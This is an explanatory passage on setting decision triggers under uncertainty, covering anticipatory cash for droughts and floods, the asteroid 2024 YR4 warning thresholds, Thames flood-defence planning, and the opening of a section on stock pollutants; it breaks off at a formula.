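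### Releasing money on a forecast

Humanitarian agencies call pre-commitment "anticipatory action". An agency first compares past forecasts with past droughts to pick a threshold, such as a 50% chance that the coming rains will be among the driest in five years, and to check how often a forecast at that threshold would have been right. It then writes a plan for who will receive what, and registers the families and their phone numbers in advance. Finally, a donor puts money in a fund and agrees that the fund will pay out when the forecast reaches the threshold, without a new appeal or meeting.

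For a drought, the agency can act in stages. A seasonal forecast in September might release money to vaccinate animals and repair wells. Poor rainfall by November could release cash for families, and satellite images of brown pasture in January could release a larger payment. Bailey recommends phasing the response this way, starting with actions that nobody will regret, since early forecasts are the least certain, and tying donors' payments to agreed triggers.

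The best-known evidence that early cash works comes from floods, which give only a few days' warning. In July 2020, when forecasts for the Jamuna River in Bangladesh reached an agreed threshold, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households by mobile phone. About three months later, Ashley Pople and other economists interviewed recipients and similar households that had not been paid. The recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They had also lost fewer assets and borrowed on less costly terms.

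The agency hadn't chosen the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the economists couldn't correct for. The study also mainly compared cash with no cash. It gives good reason to think that $53 helps a poor family in a flood, but weaker evidence that the money helps more if it arrives beforehand.

To find out whether paying earlier helps, researchers have to compare early cash with the same cash paid later. In north-east Nigeria in 2022, the International Rescue Committee paid one group of households before the worst of the floods and another group afterwards. The early group took more precautions against the flood. That is encouraging, but it matters more whether families eat better and keep more of their property.

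If a flood trial comparing early and later payments finds no difference in how families eat, this may be because the payments came only a few weeks apart, or because families could borrow in between. Early payment could still matter a great deal in a drought, where the later payment might come after a family has lost its herd. The result of a flood trial, whether null or positive, therefore doesn't settle the case for acting early on drought.

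### When the forecast is wrong

The cost-loss rule says how likely a drought has to be before early payment is worthwhile. It needs one change for cash, because money given to poor people is still useful to them if the rains turn out well. Let C be the cost of the payment, A the loss it prevents if the drought comes, and s the value of the payment in a good year as a share of its cost. Paying early is then worthwhile when

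p > C(1 − s)/(A − sC).

If a payment prevents losses of three times its cost in a drought but has no value in a good year, it is worth making only when the probability of drought exceeds 33%. If it still provides benefits equal to 60% of its cost in a good year, the threshold falls to 17%. This is a good reason to choose cash or animal vaccines over measures such as emergency water trucks, which have little use if it rains.

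The false alarm still costs the fund money. Money paid to Kenyan families in a year with good rains can't go to Sudanese families who are hungry that year, and a fund that pays out too often will be empty when a real drought comes.

Forecasts also miss droughts. Malawi's government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that uses a computer model to estimate from rainfall how many people need help. In the 2015–16 drought, the estimate was about 20,000, too low to trigger a payment, but some 6.5 million people needed food. The model used data for a different type of maize from the one farmers were growing. The agency corrected this and paid about $8 million, but the money arrived many months after the harvest had failed. Automatic payments can fail when the model behind them is wrong, so a sensible fund keeps some money that people can release on their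 own judgement.

The two kinds of error harm different people. When a donor pays out for a drought that doesn't come, it wastes some money. When a forecast misses a drought, or the donor ignores the forecast, herders lose their animals and sometimes their children. The person who decides whether to pay usually works for the donor. In 30 interviews with donor, agency and early-warning staff, Bailey found that officials felt accountable for wasting taxpayers' money but much less so for acting late. An unnecessary payment was easy to trace to whoever had approved it and could damage that person's career. Officials who decide whether to evacuate the area around a volcano face the same problem, except that the people who suffer from a missed famine are usually in another country and can't vote the donor official's government out.

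Everyday office problems also caused delays. Staff in the affected countries emailed warnings to headquarters and considered their duty done, but managers there might get more than 100 messages a day. In one agency, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they wrongly believed an emergency response would put them over budget. In Kenya, agencies held back partly because they hoped the next rains would be good. They could have found out by waiting until June, but the herds would have been dying by then.

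### War and political choice

Many people who study famines think the attention to forecasts is misplaced. They point out that droughts are common and famines are rare, and that the difference is usually a war or a government that doesn't care whether certain people eat. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because leaders who allowed one would lose power. On this view, donors and governments in 2011 had all the information they needed and made a political choice.

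Somalia offers considerable support for this. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the famine areas, had banned the World Food Programme and most large charities. Donors had anti-terrorism rules meant to keep aid out of the group's hands, and Bailey calls delay an "obvious and inevitable consequence" of those policies. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* summarises research that listed five conditions for a timely response, including access, funding and legal protection for aid workers, and found that none was met. The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, which had severe food crises but no declared famine.

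Al-Shabaab wasn't stopping aid agencies in Kenya and Ethiopia, but accurate warnings still didn't lead to enough early action. The slow emails, cautious donors and hope for rain must also have contributed to the delay, at least there.

Somalia's experience in 2017 also suggests that acting on a forecast can help even in a war. The Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts* describes 2011 as a sudden collapse and 2017 as a crisis that worsened but stopped short of famine. Donors had given money in response to the risk of famine in 2017, though by then a permanent federal government had also replaced the transitional one of 2011. Checchi and Robinson's model linked low wages relative to food prices with far more deaths where food aid was absent than where it was present, and aid seems to have contained the effects of an earlier food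 crisis in 2008.

In 2022, after another large response, Somalia avoided a famine declaration, but an estimated 43,000 more people died than normal. Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2* called the international commitment to anticipatory action half-hearted and said aid was again coming too late.

Governments can remove some political obstacles in advance. In early August 2011, about two weeks after the famine declaration, the United States eased its anti-terrorism rules so that charities could work in al-Shabaab's territory with less fear of prosecution. It could have agreed in 2010 to ease them as soon as a famine warning was issued, which would have saved months and cost very little. Al-Shabaab might still have kept the charities out.

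A better forecast does little to help where an army is deliberately keeping food out. In July 2024 a review committee of independent experts confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan, after more than 15 months of fighting that had severely restricted aid. The committee confirmed famine in Gaza in August 2025 and in the besieged Sudanese city of El Fasher that November. Everyone already knew that people in these places were short of food, and money released by a rainfall forecast couldn't get a truck past a checkpoint. A useful trigger in such places would have to commit governments to diplomatic pressure or sanctions, which they are least willing to promise in advance.

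### Less money and weaker warnings in 2025 and 2026

FEWS NET went offline in late January 2025, after the US government froze foreign aid, and returned around the middle of the year. Until then, aid agencies had to plan without its forecasts. The interruption showed how much of the world's famine warning depended on one government's budget.

Funding fell further in 2025, when the UN's humanitarian appeals raised about $12 billion, the lowest amount in a decade and roughly half the previous year's total. For 2026 the UN asked for $33 billion and identified $23 billion of that as most urgent.

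Cuts like these particularly harm early action. An agency that can help only half the people on its list will understandably start with those who are already starving, so a herder whose goats are still healthy in December ranks low. By the following June, the herder may have no goats and be near the top of the list, but help then costs more and can no longer save the herd.

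## Asteroid 2024 YR4: thresholds agreed in advance

Astronomers and space agencies have agreed on thresholds for asteroids that specify what should happen next and, unlike a famine declaration, usually who should do it. They first used these thresholds in January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Within two months of finding it, astronomers had established that it would miss.

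### Three thresholds

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a collaboration of observatories and orbit specialists. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would plan a mission to a dangerous asteroid. The table gives the thresholds in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

| Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact | Action |
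|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Above 10 m | Any | IAWN issues a warning |
| Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years | SMPAG starts planning possible missions |
| Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years | Planning begins on the ground, for example for evacuation |

These are graduated triggers, which start with easy actions and add more demanding ones as the danger becomes clearer. SMPAG describes the 1% level as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. Mission planning also starts at 1%, because missions take so long. With several decades' warning, agencies could first send a spacecraft to study the asteroid, and perhaps leave a radio transponder on it to track its orbit.

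Planning on the ground can wait until the probability of impact reaches 10%, when astronomers can work out the risk corridor, the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might hit. The table doesn't specify who would do this planning, but in practice it would be the governments of the countries in the corridor.

### From discovery to the all-clear

ATLAS, an asteroid survey, photographed 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia added measurements over the next 12 hours. The centres that check new orbits for impacts then found a possible collision in 2032. For the next month, astronomers reported new positions almost daily, without waiting for any threshold to be reached.

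The impact probability crossed 1% on 27 January, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) waited until three centres had independently calculated the risk and agreed, then notified the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs on 29 January, so verification and decision took two days. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) put the probability at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible as far as 50 km from the impact. It also gave the asteroid an almost 99% chance of passing safely.

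SMPAG's threshold was harder to apply, because 50 metres lay within the estimated range of sizes. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group met on 5 and 6 February and thought it too early to act. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), the group planned to look again in late April or early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view. If the asteroid still seemed larger than 50 metres and more than 1% likely to hit, the group would send the UN a recommendation. So SMPAG still used some judgement about when to act on its numerical thresholds.

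The probability of impact peaked on 18 February at 3.1%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's calculation peaked at 2.8%. The probability fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and gave the all-clear.

A similar alarm in 2004 ended even faster. Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, briefly had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth. Within days, astronomers found it in images taken three months earlier, which ruled out the impact. For 2024 YR4, the archive images IAWN had by late January 2025 went back only two days before the discovery, so astronomers needed new observations. They made none between 9 and 15 February because the full moon made the sky too bright. By then the asteroid had faded so much that only large telescopes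 could follow it.

### Why the odds rose before they fell

Astronomers never know an asteroid's orbit exactly. They calculate a region where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact, and the probability of impact is roughly the share of that region the Earth fills. For 2024 YR4 the region was long and thin, so it can be treated as a line.

Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 1,000,000 km long, all equally likely, and the Earth lies on that line. The Earth is 12,756 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If more observations shorten the line to 200,000 km and the Earth no longer lies on it, the chance falls to zero.

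ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. The actual calculation is more complicated because some positions in the region are more likely than others.

Because of this pattern, it is a mistake to extrapolate from a rising probability. If an estimate of 1.3% is sound, only 1.3 in every 100 such asteroids will hit. At most 13 of the 100 can reach 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, because one in ten of those that reach it will hit.

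### How long a deflection takes

In September 2022 NASA's DART mission tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) calls the mission "a complete success". The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, but it shortened the asteroid's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about half an hour.

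A change this small can be enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to go round the sun, so it arrives a little earlier or later each time. As a rough rule, a change in speed v moves the asteroid after a time t by

distance = 3vt.

To move an asteroid from a direct hit to a near miss, a mission has to shift it by about the Earth's radius, or 6,400 km. That requires changing its speed by about 7 cm per second if the spacecraft strikes one year before the impact date, but only 0.7 cm per second if it strikes ten years before.

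2024 YR4 has about one sixteenth the volume of Dimorphos. If it is made of similar rock, the same blow might change its speed by about 4 cm per second, which would be enough to make it miss the Earth if the spacecraft struck about a year and a half before the impact date. This is only a rough guide, since a small asteroid might break apart and some pieces might still hit the Earth.

DART took just over five years from the start of its preliminary design in 2017 to the crash. Adding a year and a half for the push to take effect brings the response time to nearly seven years. In February 2025, the possible impact was almost eight years away, so a mission at DART's pace would have had about a year to spare.

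Agencies could probably work faster in an emergency, but they would face problems that DART didn't. NASA chose DART's target for its convenience, whereas a dangerous asteroid may be hard to reach for years at a time. In 2014, NASA and the American emergency agency FEMA practised with a similar warning time. According to SMPAG, their imaginary asteroid was 140 to 300 metres across and appeared about seven years before impact, which gave the participants enough time to develop and fly a deflection campaign. But an exercise can't show whether engineers would finish a real spacecraft on time.

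### Acting before the odds are settled

DART cost about $325 million. At a 1.3% probability of impact, the cost-loss rule would justify a similar mission that was certain to work if the impact would do more than about $25 billion of damage. An impact on a large city could easily exceed that, though much of the corridor of possible impact points for 2024 YR4 was ocean.

Even so, it made sense not to start building in January 2025. Waiting a month used little of the year to spare, and there was a good chance that more observations would show the mission was unnecessary. The observations were cheap because the telescopes and staff were already there. SMPAG's early planning would mostly have taken engineers' and officials' time.

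The trigger can be as low as 1% mainly because the first steps take only some telescope time and a few meetings. At that level, about 99 in 100 warnings will be false alarms.

However, the agencies couldn't have kept waiting. From April 2025 until June 2028, the asteroid would be too faint to observe from the ground. IAWN warned in January that the probability could reach "a couple tens of percent" before the asteroid faded. If it had been 20% in April, waiting three years for new observations would have exceeded the year to spare by two years. A mission started in June 2028 at DART's pace would have reached the asteroid in September 2033, nine months after the impact date.

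So the agencies would have had to decide in spring 2025 whether to start building, when there was an 80% chance that the mission was unnecessary. They could have limited the cost by paying for the design first and reviewing the project before each larger contract.

IAWN had planned to notify the UN if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN 2025). The third trigger depended on a date as well as a probability. Such a trigger is useful whenever people know that information will stop arriving, because otherwise they may keep waiting for data that can't arrive in time.

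### When only evacuation remains

If astronomers find an asteroid two years before it hits, a mission at DART's pace can't reach it in time. Unless a suitable spacecraft is already built, governments can only evacuate people and prepare for the damage.

Evacuating people for 2024 YR4 would be easier in one respect than evacuating them from a volcano, because astronomers knew that any impact would come on 22 December 2032. People could leave a few days beforehand and, if the asteroid missed, go home the next day. An evacuation this short could be worthwhile at a lower probability of disaster than one lasting months.

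Deciding where to evacuate is harder. In January 2025, the corridor where the asteroid might hit ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. That area is too large to evacuate, although the blast from a single impact would affect only a small part of it. A circle with a radius of 50 km, for example, covers about 7,900 square kilometres. Better observations would have narrowed the corridor, but the asteroid would not come within radar range until 2032. Evacuation also can't save buildings, and an asteroid several kilometres across would leave hardly anywhere safe.

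Some asteroids arrive without warning. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 18 metres across, but it injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Even a few hours' notice would have let officials tell people to stay away from windows. SMPAG set the minimum asteroid size for planning on the ground at 20 metres partly because of this event.

New telescopes will soon find many more asteroids tens of metres across, but finding them won't always settle whether they are dangerous. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that these objects fade quickly and that there may not be enough large telescopes to follow them all. More asteroids might then stay above a 1% chance of impact for months or years.

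Emergency services have had less practice with asteroid threats than astronomers have. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of its February meeting suggests using an impact probability above 10% in the next international exercise, so that emergency services take part.

### The chance of hitting the Moon

When astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. Further observations raised this to 4.3%. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimated that an impact would release as much energy as 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and leave a crater about 1 km wide. The debris could have endangered satellites and astronauts.

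Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn more, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. Before these observations, the best estimate put it 269,000 km from the Earth along one axis, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if that distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 km. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of an impact was about 4.2%, close to the published figure.

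The new observations changed the estimate to 280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km. The nearest position that would lead to an impact was now 28 standard errors away, so de Wit and colleagues could rule out an impact. NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

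The agreed thresholds cover only impacts on Earth. At its February 2026 meeting, IAWN decided that it did not need to issue formal alerts for other impacts, though it might do more if people were in danger. That seems reasonable while few people work near the Moon, but satellite operators would also want a warning.

### Who would order a deflection

No international body has the authority to order a deflection. SMPAG can assess the options "for consideration by the member states", as the Global Challenges Foundation puts it. A country with the right rockets could act alone, and countries could disagree about whether or how to act. A nuclear explosion might push an asteroid harder than a spacecraft could, but the Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a separate treaty bars many countries from carrying out nuclear explosions in space.

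Deflection could also shift the danger from one country to another. If a spacecraft pushed the asteroid too weakly, the impact point might move along the corridor from the ocean to a city. The people there would want to know who had approved the mission and who would pay for the damage. In February 2025, SMPAG's legal working group was still preparing a report on liability, the duty to act and possible decision-making bodies. Funding for the group's coordinator had run out the previous August, and SMPAG was looking for more.

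Governments could settle much of this before the next warning. A year-long dispute over 2024 YR4 would have left no time to spare.

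## Flood defences on the Thames: decisions decades before the water rises

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river in east London, keeps storm tides out of the city. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, says in its guidance *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that the barrier will stop giving enough protection around 2070. The agency wants to decide by 2040 how to strengthen or replace it.

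A new flood defence on the Thames may need to be planned thirty years ahead, even though the sea at the river's mouth has been rising by less than 4 mm a year. London waited about that long for the present barrier. A North Sea flood in 1953 killed about 300 people in England and led the government to look for a defence, and the barrier began working in 1982. Construction took only the last eight years or so. Most of the time before that went on arguments over the design, shipping and cost.

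### Two ways the barrier can fail

A storm in the North Sea can push a high tide far above its normal level. When forecasters expect this, the Thames Barrier closes to keep the water out of central London. Walls upstream of the barrier therefore only have to hold back ordinary high tides, while those downstream have to withstand storm tides as well. The whole system protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of the estuary's long-term plan.

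The Thames Barrier now protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. As the sea rises, a severe storm tide could eventually pass over the barrier.

The barrier could also wear out from overuse. As the sea rises, even some ordinary tides would overtop the upstream walls, so the gates have to close more often. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because each closure leaves less time for maintenance and gets in the way of ships. Raising the upstream walls reduces the number of closures, because the gates can stay open on higher tides.

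False alarms also count towards the 50. If forecasters are unsure whether a tide will be high enough to cause a flood, the barrier closes as a precaution. The agency's projections assume that by 2040 every forecast of a high tide will be accurate to within 0.2 metres. If forecasts are less accurate than that, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier.

### The deadlines

The Environment Agency began work on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2002, published it in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The table gives the current deadlines.

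| Deadline | Work to finish by then |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some downstream walls by 30 to 60 cm; choose the future of the barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the strengthened or new barrier working; raise downstream walls by a further 100 to 150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by a further 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates and with locks for ships |

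There are seven options for 2070. Two would upgrade the existing barrier, either alone or with four areas of marsh where flood water could collect. Four involve a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with one or two sets of gates. The last would add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier.

The agency finds that the two upgrades and the two new barriers with single gates have similar costs and benefits. Double gates cost more, and current projections of sea-level rise don't justify them by 2070. But the agency expects London to need them by 2120 whichever option is chosen, because the barrier may eventually have to close on every high tide. The option chosen in 2040 may therefore remain in its original form for only about fifty years.

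The 2023 update moved the date for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 but kept 2070 as the date for the new defences, allowing 30 years for the response instead of 20. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need the extra time. If the agency had kept to 2050 and the work took 30 years, the new defences would have been 10 years late, even if the sea rose exactly as predicted. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

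The deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050. The 2021 review had already suggested that this might be necessary, because the agency was using higher figures for projected sea-level rise and current spring tide levels.

### Finding the decision point

The Thames planners used a method now known as adaptive pathways. A pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which takes over before the previous one stops working. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* (Valente and Pinho, 2025) describes the planners' first map of pathways, which was organised by rise in water level rather than by date. On one pathway, a rise of 0.2 metres called for raising small defences. At 0.6 metres, the operators would turn the barrier's gates further than usual to hold back higher water. At 0.9 metres, engineers would improve the barrier itself and raise the downstream walls.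 Together, the pathways covered a rise of up to 4.2 metres by 2100.

Since these levels don't depend on how soon the sea reaches them, when projections change planners can keep the same map and alter only the dates. They can also switch from one pathway to another if the sea rises faster than expected.

To find when a decision is due, planners work out when the current measure will stop working and subtract the time the next one takes to prepare and build. The steady-growth formula is too simple for this, because sea-level rise is accelerating. If the rate is g when the response starts and grows by a each year, the sea rises by gR + ½aR² during the response, and the trigger should be at

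T = L − gR − ½aR².

If the sea is rising at 5 mm a year and that rate grows by 0.1 mm a year each year, the water rises 195 mm in thirty years, compared with 150 mm at a steady rate. A city that set its trigger 150 mm below the limit would have only about 24 years to respond, so its defences would be about six years late. The value of g is the rate when the water reaches the trigger, which may be higher than today's. If the water reaches the trigger twenty years from now, the rate will be 7 mm a year and the water will rise 255 mm during the thirty-year response.

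Suppose the same city's walls protect it until the sea is 300 mm higher than today. Raising them takes 15 years and extends that protection to 800 mm, after which the city needs a barrier that takes 30 years to build. The sea reaches 300 mm in year 42 and 800 mm in year 86. The city therefore has to decide on the walls by year 27, when the sea has risen about 170 mm, and on the barrier by year 56, when it has risen about 440 mm.

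If both the initial rate and its yearly growth were twice as high, the sea would reach 800 mm in about 52 years. The barrier decision would then be due in year 22, at a rise of only about 275 mm, and a city that waited for 440 mm would decide too late. Planners can leave the levels at which measures fail unchanged on the map, but they have to keep revising the levels at which they need to decide.

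The city should also keep the barrier option open while it decides about the walls, for example by keeping houses off the land the barrier would need. On the Thames, the agency has marked areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, though it would need only part of the land. It wants the land secured by 2050. Until it picks an option, it needs rights to land for all of them, which is expensive where demand for land is high.

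### How long it takes to see the sea speed up

Suppose yearly average sea level varies naturally with a standard deviation of 30 mm, independently from year to year. A trend fitted to ten years of readings then has a standard error of about 3.3 mm a year, so a true rise of 5 mm a year could easily look like 2 or 8. With thirty years of readings, the standard error falls to about 0.6 mm a year.

Acceleration is harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, it would typically take nearly fifty years of readings to detect, with 95% confidence, that the rate of rise was increasing by 0.1 mm a year every year. By year 50 the sea would have risen 375 mm and the rate of rise would have doubled to 10 mm a year. If scientists could remove half the variation by correcting for weather and tides, they would need about 37 years. Both periods are longer than a thirty-year response. Detection can take longer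 still in real seas, because years with high sea levels often come in groups.

The Thames has a long sea-level record. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose relative to the land by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. With the variation assumed above, the second figure would have a standard error of about 0.7 mm a year, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But some natural cycles last decades, and 28 years is a short period in which to distinguish them from a lasting change.

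Closures of the Thames Barrier are a much worse indicator. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the number of closures per decade rose from four in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s, then stayed almost level at 74 in the 2010s. But 50 of those closures came in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, and only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten. The Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase up to mid-2020. The 2013–14 closures would have met a trigger of 50 in any one year, although the limit is an average of 50 a year and most years had five or fewer.

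### Measured levels and projections

A trigger based on measured sea level is useful because people can check it against a tide gauge. But today's measurements are little help in predicting how high the sea will be in 2100. If the sea at Southend kept rising at 3.6 mm a year, it would be about 40 cm above its 1990 level by then. The highest official projection, which the agency uses, is 1.15 metres, and reaching it would take an average rise of nearly 13 mm a year from 2018 to 2100.

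Recent measurements can't rule out the highest projection. The agency judged that the recent rate of rise was comparable to the rate in that projection, because most of the projected rise comes later. Stephens and colleagues likewise note that different projections differ little over the next few decades. A government that waited to see which one was right would lose much of the time it needs to build.

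Basing triggers on projections gives more time, but also gives people more to argue about. The agency plans for the highest projection because a flood in London would be so damaging, but the sea may well rise more slowly, and building too early wastes money. To take invented figures, if a barrier costs £5 billion and the government could otherwise earn 3% a year on the money, building ten years early costs about £1.7 billion. Building ten years late costs about £5 billion on average if, during that time, London has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that does £50 billion of damage. On these figures, planning for a fast rise is reasonable even if a slower one is more likely, but not if a fast rise is very unlikely.

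Revised projections can also move deadlines earlier or later. In the 2021 review, the agency expected that a lower estimate of today's storm tides might allow it to raise the downstream walls later than planned, even though it had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise. The 2023 update kept that deadline at 2040.

The plan combines both kinds of evidence. The required wall heights stay fixed, while the agency uses projections to set the dates for raising the walls and checks those dates against ten indicators every five years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, barrier closures and the condition of the walls. The Dutch government's signal monitoring system also combines both kinds of evidence. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* lists projected sea-level rise among the system's indicators, along with how much sand the beaches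 need, how often storm barriers close and how well the land drains.

Brand and Haigh describe an improved computer model that runs many simulations with different tides, storms, river flows and forecasting errors to estimate a range for the number of closures each year. Its results influenced the plan's deadlines. If its assumptions are sound, it can show that the 50-closure limit is approaching well before there is a clear trend in the count.

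Planners make these choices under what they call deep uncertainty. The National Research Council uses the term for cases in which decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely different futures are. It recommends robust strategies, which do reasonably well across many futures even if another strategy would be better in the most likely one. A transport agency, for instance, might leave an existing coastal road alone until its next renovation but account for the rising sea when it chooses the route of a new one, because a badly placed road would be expensive to protect or move later.

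### Whether a distant deadline encourages delay

A plan with a decision date of 2040 can give today's politicians an excuse to do nothing. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that critics already think London is moving too slowly. The Environment Agency replied that it would draw up a roadmap for choosing an option, which could lead to a decision before 2040. It is still unclear who will pay. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion. The estimate has risen by about 50% since 2012, partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

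The limit might also come before 2070. Ivan Haigh, who worked on the closure model, said in an article republished by e-mc2.gr that he was fairly confident the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060. Even that depended on better forecasts, higher walls and no longer closing the barrier for river floods. If a replacement took thirty years, the decision would be due in 2030 for the barrier to be replaced by 2060, and should have been made by 2020 for it to be replaced by 2050. Haigh didn't say that the barrier would fail on those dates, but they fall before the agency's deadline. The agency has promised to reassess all the options by 2030, and it could use that review to decide early.

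Later governments can also change the plan. At least three general elections are due before 2040, and a minister who wanted to save money could favour a lower projection and a later date. The plan makes this easier because its dates are expected to move. Fixing the heights offers some protection, since a minister who wanted to postpone the work would have to argue that the sea was rising more slowly or that engineers could build faster, and others could check both claims.

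Even if the government keeps to the plan, it needs others to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. Under an 1879 law, it can repair neglected walls in London and recover the cost from the owners. Outside London, it has no express power to force owners to maintain theirs.

### If the ice breaks up quickly

A sudden loss of Antarctic ice could make the sea rise faster than planners can upgrade the defences. Their early extreme scenario was a rise of 4.2 metres in a century, or 42 mm a year on average. At that rate, the sea would rise 1.26 metres during a thirty-year response. They later lowered the top of the range to 2.7 metres, or 27 mm a year on average. Raising a wall by 50 cm would then provide less than 19 years of protection, which isn't enough time to plan and build a new barrier.

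*Adapting to rates versus amounts of climate change* (Shayegh, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz, 2016) points out that most adaptation strategies prepare for a new fixed climate, although the climate is likely to keep changing far into the future. A flood wall's height alone therefore doesn't show how long the wall will be useful. If each measure lasts for less time than the next one takes to build, the city falls further behind with every step. It then needs a much larger measure, or has to move people.

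A rapid acceleration in sea level rise at the tide gauges may show that the climate has passed a tipping point, but by then much of the warning time could be gone. Watching the ice sheets themselves could give an earlier signal, but with more false alarms. Governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to such a signal. Completing the design of a barrier and getting the permits would be a sensible first step, since neither commits anyone to build.

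### London, the Netherlands and New Zealand so far

London has not yet reached the hardest decision in its plan. The method worked in the 2023 update, when the review found that the old dates left too little time and the agency brought them forward. Finding billions of pounds when the deadline comes will be much harder.

An earlier test is due in 2035, when the Environment Agency intends to stop closing the Thames Barrier for smaller river floods. Fewer closures will help the barrier last longer but increase the risk of flooding in parts of west London. Through its *West London Communities project*, the agency has modelled the effects and planned to consult residents in 2026 on other ways to protect them. Without other protection, these residents would have to accept more flooding, so they have a strong reason to oppose the change.

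The Netherlands has used adaptive pathways nationwide through its Delta Programme, which began in 2010. The programme tested its strategies against sea-level rises of 0.35 and 0.85 metres by 2100. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* reports that the Dutch could continue to rely on embankments and extra sand for at least several centuries. If this is right, rising water won't soon force them to change their approach, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a government will make a painful change on time. They may still prefer other measures that cost less or bring more benefits.

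New Zealand could face such a choice sooner. In the flood-counting design that Stephens and colleagues tested there, the ten-year periods for the early signal, the trigger and the limit start in 2030, 2043 and 2054, according to the median estimates. Counting the floods for the trigger could take until 2053, leaving almost no time to build a wall or move a town before the limit period begins. Planners therefore need to do most of their work when the early signal comes, or before. Some coasts have even less time. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, storms add little to the tides, so a small rise in the sea makes floods much more frequent, and the signal designed for New Zealand is already occurring.

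Stephens and colleagues struggled to find a flood-based trigger that would reliably come before the limit, but not decades before it. They suggest also using social and economic signs, such as insurers withdrawing cover or banks refusing mortgages. These signs may come before the floods do, because insurers and banks look ahead. But a family that can no longer insure its house will also struggle to sell it, so a town that waits for this sign may need to help people pay for the move.

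## Ozone loss and carbon dioxide: harms that outlast their cause

Some harms depend much more on how much of a substance has built up over the years than on how much people are adding now. Economists call the accumulated amount a stock and the yearly addition a flow. The stock of chlorine in the upper atmosphere destroys ozone, and the stock of carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet. Cutting emissions slows the growth of these harms but doesn't undo the damage already done.

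Let S be the stock, E the amount people add each year and k the share that natural processes remove each year. The stock then changes each year by

E − kS.

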